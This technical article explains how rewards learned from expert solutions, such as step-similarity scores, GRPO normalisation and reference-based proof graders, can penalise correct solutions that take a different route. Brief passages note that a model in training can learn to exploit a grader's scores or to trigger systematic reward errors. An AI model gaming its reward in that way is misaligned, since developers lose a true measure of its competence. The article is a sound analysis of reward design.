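# When rewards learned from expert solutions penalise other correct solutions

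## Learning a reward from expert solutions

Developers teach language models to solve problems partly by showing them solutions that experts have written. One family of training methods uses these solutions to learn a reward, which is a numerical score for any new solution the model writes, and then trains the model to score well. This is useful because in many fields good solutions are plentiful, but nobody has an automatic way to grade a new one. However, most problems have several correct solutions. If the score rises with resemblance to the expert's solution, a correct solution can score lower just because it takes a different approach, sometimes as low as a wrong one.

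### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a chain of decisions in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the choice, and the only effect of the choice is to add that token to the text. For example, a model might continue "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model writes that text. The model is therefore a *policy*, which here means a probability distribution over all the solutions it might write for a given problem.

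A reasoning model writes out its working, called the *trace*, before it gives an answer. Suppose an expert adds up the first ten odd numbers by pairing 1 with 19, 3 with 17, and so on to 9 with 11. Each of the five pairs adds up to 20, so the final answer is 100. The pairing is the *route*, meaning the method and the sequence of steps, and 100 is the *conclusion*.

When a developer trains on this solution, it becomes a *demonstration*. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes a demonstration as a triple $(x, z^\star, y^\star)$ of question, expert trace and final answer. The expert need not be human. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses human solutions for a set of arithmetic word problems, but its medical and general-science demonstrations come from language models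 (doctors checked the medical ones). Many collections also lack the expert trace. For example, a highly rated answer on a question-and-answer website is usually only a partial demonstration, because it rarely comes with the thinking that produced it.

### Copying, token by token

The plainest use of a demonstration is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the expert's exact text becomes more probable. With $t_1, \dots, t_N$ for the tokens of the expert's trace and answer together, training maximises

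$$\log \pi_\theta(z^\star, y^\star \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $t_{<i}$ is everything the expert wrote before token $i$. At each position the model sees the expert's text up to that point, and training raises the probability of the expert's next token.

The sum depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the expert's tokens. If the model gives probability 0.5 to the expert's next token, the loss at that position is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, whether the other half went to a harmless synonym for "pairs" or to an 18 where the expert wrote 20. The formula also has no term for solutions the expert did not write. Because probabilities over all possible texts sum to one, raising the probability of the expert's text lowers the total probability of all other texts, and nothing in the objective prevents correct solutions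 from losing probability.

Specialists in robotics and control call the same procedure behaviour cloning. They have long known its main weakness, which is that the model learns to continue the expert's text but in use has to continue its own. Sun and van der Schaar restate a theorem from 2011 that quantifies the effect. If a cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would have reached, the best available guarantee on its expected number of errors over $T$ steps grows with $T^2\epsilon$, because one error leads into unfamiliar text, where more errors follow. For a solution of 200 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that term is 40. For a policy that trains in the situations it reaches by itself, the term is $T\epsilon$, or 0.2. Such training requires an expert to say what should come next in the model's own half-finished text, and a fixed file of solutions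 doesn't contain that information.

The theorem counts any choice that differs from the expert's as an error. That may be good enough for steering a car along a road, but in a proof it counts a correct alternative method as wrong at nearly every step.

### Sampling and scoring

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a solution, the solution is scored, and training makes high-scoring solutions more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x, o)]$, where $o$ is a complete solution drawn from the policy and $R$ is the scoring rule. In mathematics and programming, $R$ can simply be 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 if not. This is an *outcome reward*, and Wang and colleagues point out that it reinforces any trace that leads to a correct answer. The model therefore no longer has to follow the one solution that a person wrote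 down.

How large a push should each solution get? Most of the methods in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. The Chinese company DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale in its reasoning model R1. For one problem the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. If $\mu$ is the mean of these rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, each solution's *advantage* is

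$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}.$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal (*OR Else*, 2026). The update makes a solution's tokens more probable if its reward is above the group's mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if its reward is below the mean, which gives it a negative one. For example, if an outcome reward gives 1 to three right solutions and 0 to a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73.

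The calculation measures how good each solution is only relative to the others sampled for the same problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than the older algorithms.

With an outcome reward, this normalisation does little harm to correct solutions, since they all receive a reward of 1. With a graded reward, it can lead training to push down a correct solution. If a group consists of two correct solutions with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, their advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes the second less likely. If the rewards are instead 0.71 and 0.69, the advantages are still +1 and −1 (when $\delta$ is negligible), because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. So a reward that only slightly disfavours an unfamiliar method can still push the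 policy firmly away from it, at least when the rewards in the group differ little for other reasons.

### Inferring the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a scoring rule, and a collection of expert solutions does not include one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer that rule from the experts' behaviour. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, define it as recovering a reward function for which an observed expert policy is near-optimal, meaning that the expert could hardly have scored higher on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast copying, which learns how the expert solves the task, with inverse reinforcement learning, which learns why the expert acts that way. They add that some tasks call for the expert's precise trajectory, while in others a different path to a similar end may be entirely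 valid. Mathematics is mostly of the second kind.

The usual formulation sets two learners against each other. Let $R_\phi(y)$ be the reward for a complete solution $y$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and let $p_E$ be the distribution from which the expert's solutions come. In the version that Fanconi and colleagues use, without the details of how they add up scores over tokens, the objective is

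$$\max_{\phi}\, \min_{\theta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}[R_\phi(y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R_\phi(y)].$$

The objective is the expert's mean reward minus the policy's mean reward. Training adjusts the reward to maximise this gap and the policy to minimise it. Since the policy's parameters do not appear in the expert's term, the policy can narrow the gap only by raising its own mean reward. The policy's training is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of a checker.

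Solving both halves exactly would take too much computation, so in practice training alternates between them. In most current methods, the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's solutions from the policy's. Say the reward averages 0.9 on the expert's solutions and 0.4 on the policy's. Some rounds of GRPO raise the policy's average to 0.8, because it now writes more of what the reward scores highly. Training the reward on the new solutions then makes it sensitive to some remaining difference between them and the expert's, and the gap widens again. The process can settle when no reward of the available kind separates the two sets on average.

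Cai and colleagues arrive at nearly the same procedure from another direction. They begin with the aim of supervised fine-tuning, to make the expert's answers probable, in the case where the data hold answers but no traces. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every trace that could have come before it, and there are far too many to add up. So they look for a reward $r_\phi(a, q)$, for answer $a$ to question $q$, whose best policy would make the expert's answers probable. If training also penalises the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy has a known form:

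$$\pi(a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, \exp\{r_\phi(a, q)/\beta\},$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. From this they derive the update for the reward, which raises it on the expert's answers and lowers it on the policy's. It is the same subtraction as before, now with a justification in terms of probability.

In both derivations, the minus sign applies to everything the policy writes, correct or not. A policy solution avoids this penalty only to the extent that the expert's solutions earn the same reward for the same features. The procedure therefore aims for a policy whose solutions look as if they came from the expert's distribution. Whether that policy also solves problems correctly by any sound method depends on which features the reward has learned, and the demonstrations do not determine this. Sun and van der Schaar note that inverse reinforcement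 learning finds different rewards under different assumptions. For example, the pairing solution above is optimal whether the reward is for the answer 100, for valid arithmetic, or for using the word "pairs".

### Where no checker exists

Given that uncertainty, a developer with a reliable checker has little reason to replace it with a learned reward. The main reason to learn a reward is that some tasks have no checker. Cai and colleagues list analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, where the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experimental protocol, whose quality an expert may recognise at a glance without being able to write a rule that captures it. One alternative, human preference ratings, takes time and money. Another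 is to have a fixed language model grade against a written rubric, but the model being trained can learn to exploit its scores. However, the wide variation among acceptable answers that makes a checker hard to write also makes resemblance to one expert a poor guide to quality.

To find out whether a learned reward works at all, researchers mostly test it on problems that do have a checker, and withhold the checker from training. On a puzzle that asks for 24 from four given integers, Cai and colleagues' policy solved 54.4%, against 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with the checker. On harder mathematics, with a model of 7 billion parameters, the three figures were 57.5%, 42.3% and 66.2%. (The untrained model stood at 44.2%, so copying the expert answers made it slightly worse.)

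Fanconi and colleagues report more mixed results. Their learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. One model improved from 70.1% to 85.8% on arithmetic word problems, while another fell from 47.2% to 43.3% on general science questions. Bou and colleagues' learned reward matched or beat training with a checker on multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, though its training runs were longer than those it was compared with.

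These results are good evidence that policies learn more than style from learned rewards, since a policy that only picked up an expert's phrasing would not multiply four-digit numbers better. But accuracy only measures how many answers are right, so it can rise while the reward scores some right answers much lower than others.

It also matters which part of a solution the reward is based on. Fanconi and colleagues base theirs on the whole trace, so a difference in route can affect the reward. Bou and colleagues use only the final answer, so a different route to the same answer gets the same reward. This holds when the answer is a number, but less so when the answer is itself an argument, such as a proof or a literature review, because the route is then part of the answer.

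### Four solutions to one problem

Summing the first ten odd numbers is a small enough problem to show the whole difficulty. Trace A is the expert's demonstration, and the other three traces are solutions a policy might write during training.

| Trace | Route | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (the expert's) | Makes five pairs of 20 | 100 |
| B | Uses the fact that the first *n* odd numbers sum to *n* squared, with *n* = 10 | 100 |
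| C | Copies A's wording but makes each pair 18 | 90 |
| D | Guesses a round number near 95 | 100 |

Trace B is as sound as A and arguably more elegant, but the two share almost no wording. Trace C has the same layout and sentences as A, with a few wrong digits. Trace D reaches the right answer by luck, and the same method would fail on the first twelve odd numbers, whose sum is 144. A checker that tests only the final answer would reject C and give A, B and D equal marks, even though D was a guess.

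Without the checker, the reward must be learned from Trace A alone. Which of these solutions should it rank highest, and which will it actually rank highest?

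## When two solutions are different and both correct

The answer depends on how a solution differs from the demonstration and whether it is correct. These properties are easy to confuse, and both have levels.

A solution can differ from Trace A only in its wording, as when someone writes "group the numbers in twos so that each couple sums to 20". It can also differ in the order of its steps, for example by starting with 9 and 11 and working outwards to 1 and 19. Or it can differ in method, like Trace B, which never forms pairs. A new method usually brings new wording, but new wording is weak evidence of a new method, which is the main reason differences between solutions are hard to measure.

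A solution is correct in the weaker sense if its final answer is right, and in the stronger sense if its steps are also sound, meaning that each one follows from the problem, from earlier steps or from established facts. Sound steps that reach an answer guarantee that the answer is right, but a right answer can also come from unsound steps, as with Trace D's lucky guess. From here on, a *divergent correct solution* is one that has a right answer and sound steps but takes a different route from the expert's. The *divergence penalty* is the reward it loses only because of that difference.

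| | Sound steps | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Near the expert's solution | A (answer 100) | C (answer 90) |
| Far from the expert's solution | B (answer 100) | D (answer 100) |

All four cells contain solutions, so closeness to the expert doesn't determine whether a solution is correct. A score based only on closeness would rank C above B and couldn't distinguish B from D. But if a weak policy writes mostly nonsense whenever it departs from the expert, closeness will be a fair guide to correctness until the policy improves.

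### How many routes a problem has

Researchers have relied for several years on the idea that most problems have more than one sound route to the answer. If most had only one, the cell that holds Trace B would matter little. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. They reasoned that a hard problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. On grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. This is indirect evidence that problems have many sound routes, because a vote over repeated attempts at a single method would also cancel out some arithmetic slips.

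In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) counted routes more directly. They sampled 100 solutions per training question, discarded those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Adding the distinct ones to its training data raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Pooling solutions from four models gave 12.84 distinct ones per question and an accuracy of 49.3%. Adding the duplicates back made little difference, which suggests that variety helped more than quantity. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and adding those to its training data did not improve its accuracy.

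However, Yuan and colleagues deliberately treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different equations, and counted solutions as different if they used the same equations in a different order. Their figures therefore include differences in order as well as in method, so the number of different methods must be lower than those figures.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a better count of methods in *Beyond Accuracy*. They collected the solutions that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website for 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They grouped these solutions into families by the decisive step that gives the argument its structure. Solutions that differed only in algebraic manipulation, order of computation or style of explanation went into the same family. The 80 problems had 217 families in total, an average of 2.71 per problem. Geometry had the most, at 3.3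 per problem, and combinatorics had the fewest, at 2.3. Two people independently coded 30 of the problems and agreed 93.3% of the time about which strategies were present.

Yang and colleagues also asked four language models for several strategies per problem, and the models produced 50 valid ones missing from the human collection. That brings the total to 267, or about 3.3 per problem. Competition problems probably have more alternative solutions than most, although the researchers deliberately included some for which the website had only one.

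A problem can have many recorded solutions that all use the same method. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a collection of 53,125 mathematics problems, each with 16 long solutions, and screened part of it down to 1,600 problems with at least ten usable solutions each. A language model judged that in 58% of these 1,600 problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. Those problems may still have other solution methods that are missing from the collection. Strategies can also repeat within a single response. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counts 13 solutions in one model response but only 7 distinct strategies.

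### Measuring a difference in method

All these counts depend on a rule for when two solutions are the same. People can apply such a rule by hand to 80 problems, but a large study needs an automatic measure, and so does a training reward meant to keep a policy's solutions varied.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic measures against human judgement in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They defined two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects: the mathematical tools they use, the way they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take (coordinates instead of classical geometry, for instance). Annotators with engineering-related degrees used this definition to label 80 pairs of solutions as same or different. Two annotators labelled each pair, and even with the written definition they disagreed on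 20% of the pairs.

The most common automatic measure is *embedding distance*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, define the distance between two solutions $o_i$ and $o_j$, with vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, as

$$d(o_i, o_j) = \frac{1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)}{2},$$

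which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Its typical error is to take a paraphrase for a new method. When Lee and colleagues made small changes to solutions, such as rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, pairs with the same approach ended up further apart than pairs with different approaches. They also found the opposite error. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of material whatever their method, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. The median overlap in words was 61.2%, and on problems with more overlap than that, embedding distance was much worse at recognising a different approach.

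Ju and colleagues tried to remove this surface material before measuring. A language model condenses each solution into three to five steps, described in general terms without the particular numbers. Each of the $m$ steps $a_i$ in the shorter list then pairs with the nearest step $b_j$ in the longer list, and the score is the mean distance:

$$D(S_A, S_B) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{j}\, d(a_i, b_j).$$

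Reordering steps has little effect on the step-level measure because a step can pair with any step on the other list. In a test on 100 problems, a separate language model judged whether the two solutions furthest apart under each measure used different strategies. They did in 53% of the pairs chosen with the step-level measure, 40% of those chosen with the embedding of the full text, and 27% of pairs chosen at random. The step-level measure can understate an important difference because it averages over steps. If two solutions share four steps out of five and the decisive idea is in the fifth, a distance of 0.6 on that step becomes 0.12 overall.

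Another option is to compare formulas. Wan and colleagues compute the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution in the group. Rewording the prose leaves this share unchanged, but rewriting an equation can raise it. An original argument written entirely in words scores zero because it has no formulas. The measure would also make Trace C look original because its false sum 1 + 19 = 18 appears nowhere in Trace A, even though C is a copy of A with mistakes. Wan and colleagues avoid this by rewarding variety only among solutions with a correct answer. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) reduces each solution to its arithmetic steps. This risks the opposite error, counting two identical sums as one step even when they serve different purposes in their solutions, but that was rare in its experiments.

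A classifier can learn the boundary from human examples instead. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to detect whether two responses are equivalent, and used it to group responses. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group. In their example of four jokes about programming, two rely on the double meaning of "bug". Those two score 2/3 each, and the others score 1 each.

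It is hard to decide which solutions should count as equivalent. Li and colleagues described two responses from their trained model as meaningfully distinct when both recommended the same wallet maker but for different reasons. A shopper who only wanted a name would call them the same. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, so a classifier that gives the answer too much weight will group different methods together. Pairwise decisions can also conflict. If the classifier matches the first solution with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, any grouping has to overrule one of its decisions.

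In some fields, a model can label its own solutions using a short list of strategies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, train a model to solve optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The model labels each program it writes as a call to a general-purpose solver, an exact algorithm for that type of problem, or a heuristic search, which looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. They show one tour problem that all three solve. The label can be false, so their system checks it against the code and gives no variety reward if the two don't match, for example when a program labelled as a heuristic calls an exact solver. Broad labels also hide differences, since two exact algorithms share a label even if they have nothing else in common.

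The most flexible measure is a second language model acting as judge. *LAD* (2026) has GPT-4 rate the variety of 16 solutions from 1 to 5, with instructions to treat differences in arithmetic, notation and wording as trivial. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach, and it matched their human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. The judge is reliable on clear cases, as it disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other. Its judgement on borderline cases is just one more opinion, since it disagreed on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, whose labels Lee and colleagues had settled themselves.

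Two judges can also disagree about what counts as a different strategy. In Ju and colleagues' data, one judge found a single strategy in 58% of the problems, so at most 42% could have a pair of different strategies. Yet the other judge accepted as different 53% of the pairs that the step-level measure picked. The sample of 100 problems was small, but a difference in strictness probably explains part of the gap.

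Judges seem to agree more easily on whether a solution is valid than on whether two solutions use the same strategy. Yang and colleagues used two language models to label the solutions in their study for validity and strategy, then had people check samples of the labels on which both models agreed. The human coders confirmed 99.6% of the validity labels they checked but only 84.7% of the strategy labels.

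### Cases that strain the definition

Some of this disagreement comes from how method is defined. Trace B uses the fact that the first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2$, which can be proved in two ways. One proof writes the $k$-th odd number as $k^2 - (k-1)^2$ and adds these differences up, so that everything cancels except $n^2$. The other uses induction. If the first $n-1$ odd numbers sum to $(n-1)^2$, adding the next one, $2n-1$, gives $n^2$. Both proofs depend on the same lemma, that $2k-1 = k^2 - (k-1)^2$. They would count as one strategy under Yang and colleagues' rule, since this lemma is plausibly the decisive step, but as two under Lee and colleagues' definition, since cancellation and induction are arguably different tools.

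The second proof can reasonably be called either a new method or a version of the first. The choice matters a great deal for counting routes but less for the divergence penalty. If a reward learned from the first proof gives the second a lower score only because it looks different, the second is penalised whatever we call it.

A long calculation beside a short insight raises a different problem. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one out. The longer solution takes the colour of the missing cube case by case and adds 280, 420 and 560 to get 1,260. The shorter one notices that the missing cube could simply go on top, so that every tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes. This gives

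$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1260$$

in one step. A computer could also go through all 6,561 ways of colouring eight cubes with three colours and count those the child has enough cubes for.

All three methods are correct, but they aren't equally good for every purpose. The short solution is easier to check, and the exhaustive search becomes impractical for tall towers. A developer may have good reason to give the longer solutions a lower reward. That reduction would apply even if the expert had written the long solution, so it is not a divergence penalty, which is only the reward a solution loses for differing from the demonstration.

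Whether two solutions count as different also depends on the coding rules. One model solved the problem by starting from all 6,561 colourings, subtracting those that use too many cubes of some colour, and adding back those it had subtracted twice. The rules put this solution in the same family as the three-case sum, although many mathematicians would call it a separate technique.

Lee and colleagues limit their definition to mathematics and expect other fields to need their own. In medicine, the route to an answer is harder to separate from its correctness. Suppose a doctor's written solution to a case includes asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin. A model that names the same drug without asking gives a worse answer, even if the patient turns out to have no allergy, because the check is part of what makes the treatment correct. The reward should therefore penalise the missing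 question.

The same doctor may also have asked about the patient's symptoms before the medical history, though the opposite order would have worked equally well. Giving a solution a lower score for using that opposite order would be a divergence penalty. The definition can handle both differences if it treats compulsory steps as part of correctness and leaves the rest free. But someone has to specify which steps are compulsory, because the written solution shows only which steps the doctor took.

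## Rewards that measure closeness to one written solution

The easiest way to turn an expert's solution into a reward is to measure how closely the policy's solution resembles it. The score treats every step in the expert's solution as required, so nobody has to specify which steps are. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu et al., 2025) uses a reward of this kind to help small models learn from problems they almost never solve.

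### Cutting a solution into steps

The main training set has 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek's R1. A second language model, instructed to keep R1's line of thought, rewrites each solution as a numbered list of steps. Each step has a short title followed by the working.

A solution with $N$ steps then becomes $N-1$ exercises. In exercise $k$, the policy sees the problem and the expert's first $k-1$ steps, and writes step $k$. The last step, where the final answer usually appears, is never an exercise, so the reward doesn't directly check the answer.

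Before each step, the policy can write out its thinking at any length. The reward ignores this monologue and compares only the step itself with the expert's step:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the combined length of the two texts and $M$ is the total length of the passages they share. A standard Python routine finds $M$ by locating the longest unbroken passage that appears in both texts, then searching for more on either side of it. The score ranges from 0 for steps with nothing in common to 1 for identical steps. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

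The policy makes eight attempts at each exercise, and GRPO converts their scores into advantages. Deng and colleagues drop any exercise on which the eight scores are almost equal, since those scores give little information about which attempts are better.

### Scoring the four traces by hand

The formula works on words as well as characters, so it is easy to apply by hand to the four solutions for the sum of the first ten odd numbers. The table compares each solution with Trace A, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

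| Trace | Text | Words | Words shared with A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the expert's) | Pair 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on. Each of the five pairs makes 20, so the sum is 100. | 22 | 22 | 1.00 |
| B (correct, other method) | The first n odd numbers sum to n squared. Here n is 10, so the sum is 100. | 18 | 6 | 0.30 |
| C (wrong copy) | Pair 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on. Each of the five pairs makes 18, so the sum is 90. | 22 | 20 | 0.91 |
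| D (lucky guess) | It should be a round number near 95, so the sum is 100. | 13 | 5 | 0.29 |

Trace C differs from A in only two words, so its score is $2 \times 20 / 44$, or 0.91. Trace B shares the phrase "so the sum is 100" and one "the", so its score is $2 \times 6 / 40$, or 0.30. The wrong solution scores three times as high as the correct one. Trace B also scores almost the same as the lucky guess, because nearly all of its score comes from the closing phrase they share.

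If the policy wrote B, C and D as one group, GRPO would give them advantages of −0.68, +1.41 and −0.73. Training would make the wrong solution more likely and the correct one less likely. But if the group contained only A and C, the advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would correct the false sum. The score can therefore help fix slips along the expert's route, even though it can't be used to identify a correct solution that takes another route.

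In Deng and colleagues' method, the penalty falls mainly on the first step, because that is the only point where the policy chooses a route freely. A policy that opens with the rule about squares gets a low score there. From the second exercise on, the policy is given the expert's pairs and has to continue from them. Deng and colleagues also found that showing the policy the title of the next step improved results. A title like "Pair the numbers" would make the policy unlikely to try squares.

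The policy can use the rule about squares to work out the answer in the unscored monologue, but it still has to write the pairing in the scored step to earn a high reward.

This penalty is also more serious than random noise in the reward, because a policy can learn to avoid it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and separated random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. The divergence penalty is systematic because it depends on the route a solution takes, and a policy can avoid it by giving up routes that differ from the written solution.

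### What the method achieves

Despite this weakness, the method improved accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on four collections of difficult mathematics problems. The figures below are their averages over seven scores, because they tested three of the collections in two ways.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
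| Supervised fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting partway through the expert's solution | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to the expert's steps | 27.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's steps, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Training the model to copy the expert token by token made it much worse, and training on the outcome reward alone barely changed its performance. Rewarding similarity to the expert's steps worked better than either. Dropping the exercises with nearly equal scores also helped, since the average was only 24.7 when they were kept.

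Step similarity's lead over the other methods is small, and its reported average of 27.6 doesn't match the seven scores Deng and colleagues list, which average 26.9. The corrected average is only slightly different from that of the method that starts partway through the expert's solution. This matters because that method's reward has no penalty for diverging from the expert. It starts the policy near the end of the expert's solution, rewards it only for reaching the right answer, and gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning, so the policy gets help from the demonstration but can finish by any route.

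The results on software were clearer. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 records of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixing bugs in code, and split them into 134,000 steps. The reward compared the next command from the model being trained with the recorded one. Given the files that needed repair, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 8.4% for an existing fine-tuned version of the same base model and 5.8% for the base model. When the models also had to find the files, the figures were 8.6%, 4.2% and 3.2%. The two trained models learned from different collections of records, so the data may explain some of the difference between them.

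None of these results show how often a correct step scored low because it differed from the expert's, so we can't tell from them how large the divergence penalty was in practice.

### When partial closeness is better than no signal

The main argument for a similarity reward is that an outcome reward can be useless on very hard problems. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts per group. The chance that a group contains at least one correct solution is

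$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.008.$$

In more than 99% of groups, every solution is wrong and gets a reward of 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A similarity score still distinguishes a solution that follows the expert's halfway from one that is nonsense from the first line.

The divergence penalty also does little harm here, because a policy that almost never solves a problem has almost no correct solutions of its own to lose, and the expert's solution is at least known to work.

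However, this argument weakens as the policy improves. If it solves the problem in 30% of attempts, about 94% of groups contain both right and wrong solutions, which an outcome reward scores differently. Many of the right solutions may take routes the expert didn't use, and a similarity reward would now make those routes less likely. This is a good reason to start with a similarity reward and switch to an outcome reward later, which produced the best average in Deng and colleagues' experiments. But the first stage could already have made other routes rare, and the second can only reinforce solutions the policy still writes. The switch also requires a checker, so it isn't available in the fields where developers most need to train on demonstrations.

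Deng and colleagues note that their method depends on solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and they leave other measures of similarity to future work. A measure based on meaning could in principle score Trace B as correct. Language models that grade mathematical proofs are a good test of this, because they can follow an argument instead of matching its words.

### Grading a proof against a reference

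Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so graders often receive a reference solution, or a marking scheme (a list of steps with points attached) based on one. In the odd-number example, a scheme might give two points for forming the pairs, two for showing that each pair adds up to 20, and three for the total. A grader that applied this scheme literally would give Trace B three points out of seven. A more flexible grader would accept the rule about squares in place of the pairs.

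Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much such material helps. Experts marked 435 proofs written by language models on a scale from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme as a guide but giving credit for valid alternatives. The researchers then asked language models to mark the same proofs, varying the material they were given. The results for their strongest grader, OpenAI's o3, were as follows.

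| Material given to the grader | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

A positive bias means the grader's scores were too high. So the reference helped overall, mainly by making the grader accept fewer bad proofs. It didn't lower the scores of good proofs in general. Proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points scored 0.8 points higher on average when the grader had reference material than when it didn't.

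Ma and colleagues also compared two instructions for applying the scheme. One let the grader match a different valid argument to equivalent points in the scheme, and the other told it to penalise any deviation. With o3, the strict instruction raised the average error from 0.96 to 1.10 and made marks too low by 0.30 on average. A penalty for divergence would have roughly this effect, although strictness could also lower marks for other reasons. Two weaker graders became more accurate under the strict instruction because they had been too generous. A developer with a weak grader may therefore accept some unfairness to unusual proofs so that fewer false proofs pass.

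The researchers examined their final grader's large errors and found that it marked too high about as often as too low (10.8% against 12.2%). Some of the proofs it marked too high followed the structure of the marking scheme but had false central claims, much like Trace C. When it marked too low, it had usually punished an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or demanded too much detail. These rates cover all proofs together, so they don't show how often the grader marked down a correct proof for using a different method.

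*Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) tested a grader that assessed engineering coursework by answering yes-or-no questions based on the usual solution from lectures. In a breakdown of the grader's misjudgements, valid methods that the questions hadn't anticipated account for 13.2%. This gives only a rough idea of the chance that an unusual correct solution fails, which also depends on how many students tried one. If few did, the chance could be much higher than 13.2%.

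A grader can also rely too heavily on its reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an experiment that gave five model graders a false solution as their reference. In the most extreme cases, all five gave zero to a fully correct answer solely because it disagreed with the false one. A false reference is a harsher test than a correct one, but the result shows that a grader able to follow an argument may still give the reference more weight than the argument.

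References can also be wrong by accident. *RubricCraft* (2026) used solutions from three families of models to find faults in marking criteria for spreadsheet tasks. In an audit of 19 repairs that came from comparing these solutions, the reference was wrong in 11. The audit looked only at cases where something had already seemed wrong, so references in general are probably much more reliable. But when several independent solutions disagree with a reference, it is worth checking the reference before penalising the solutions.

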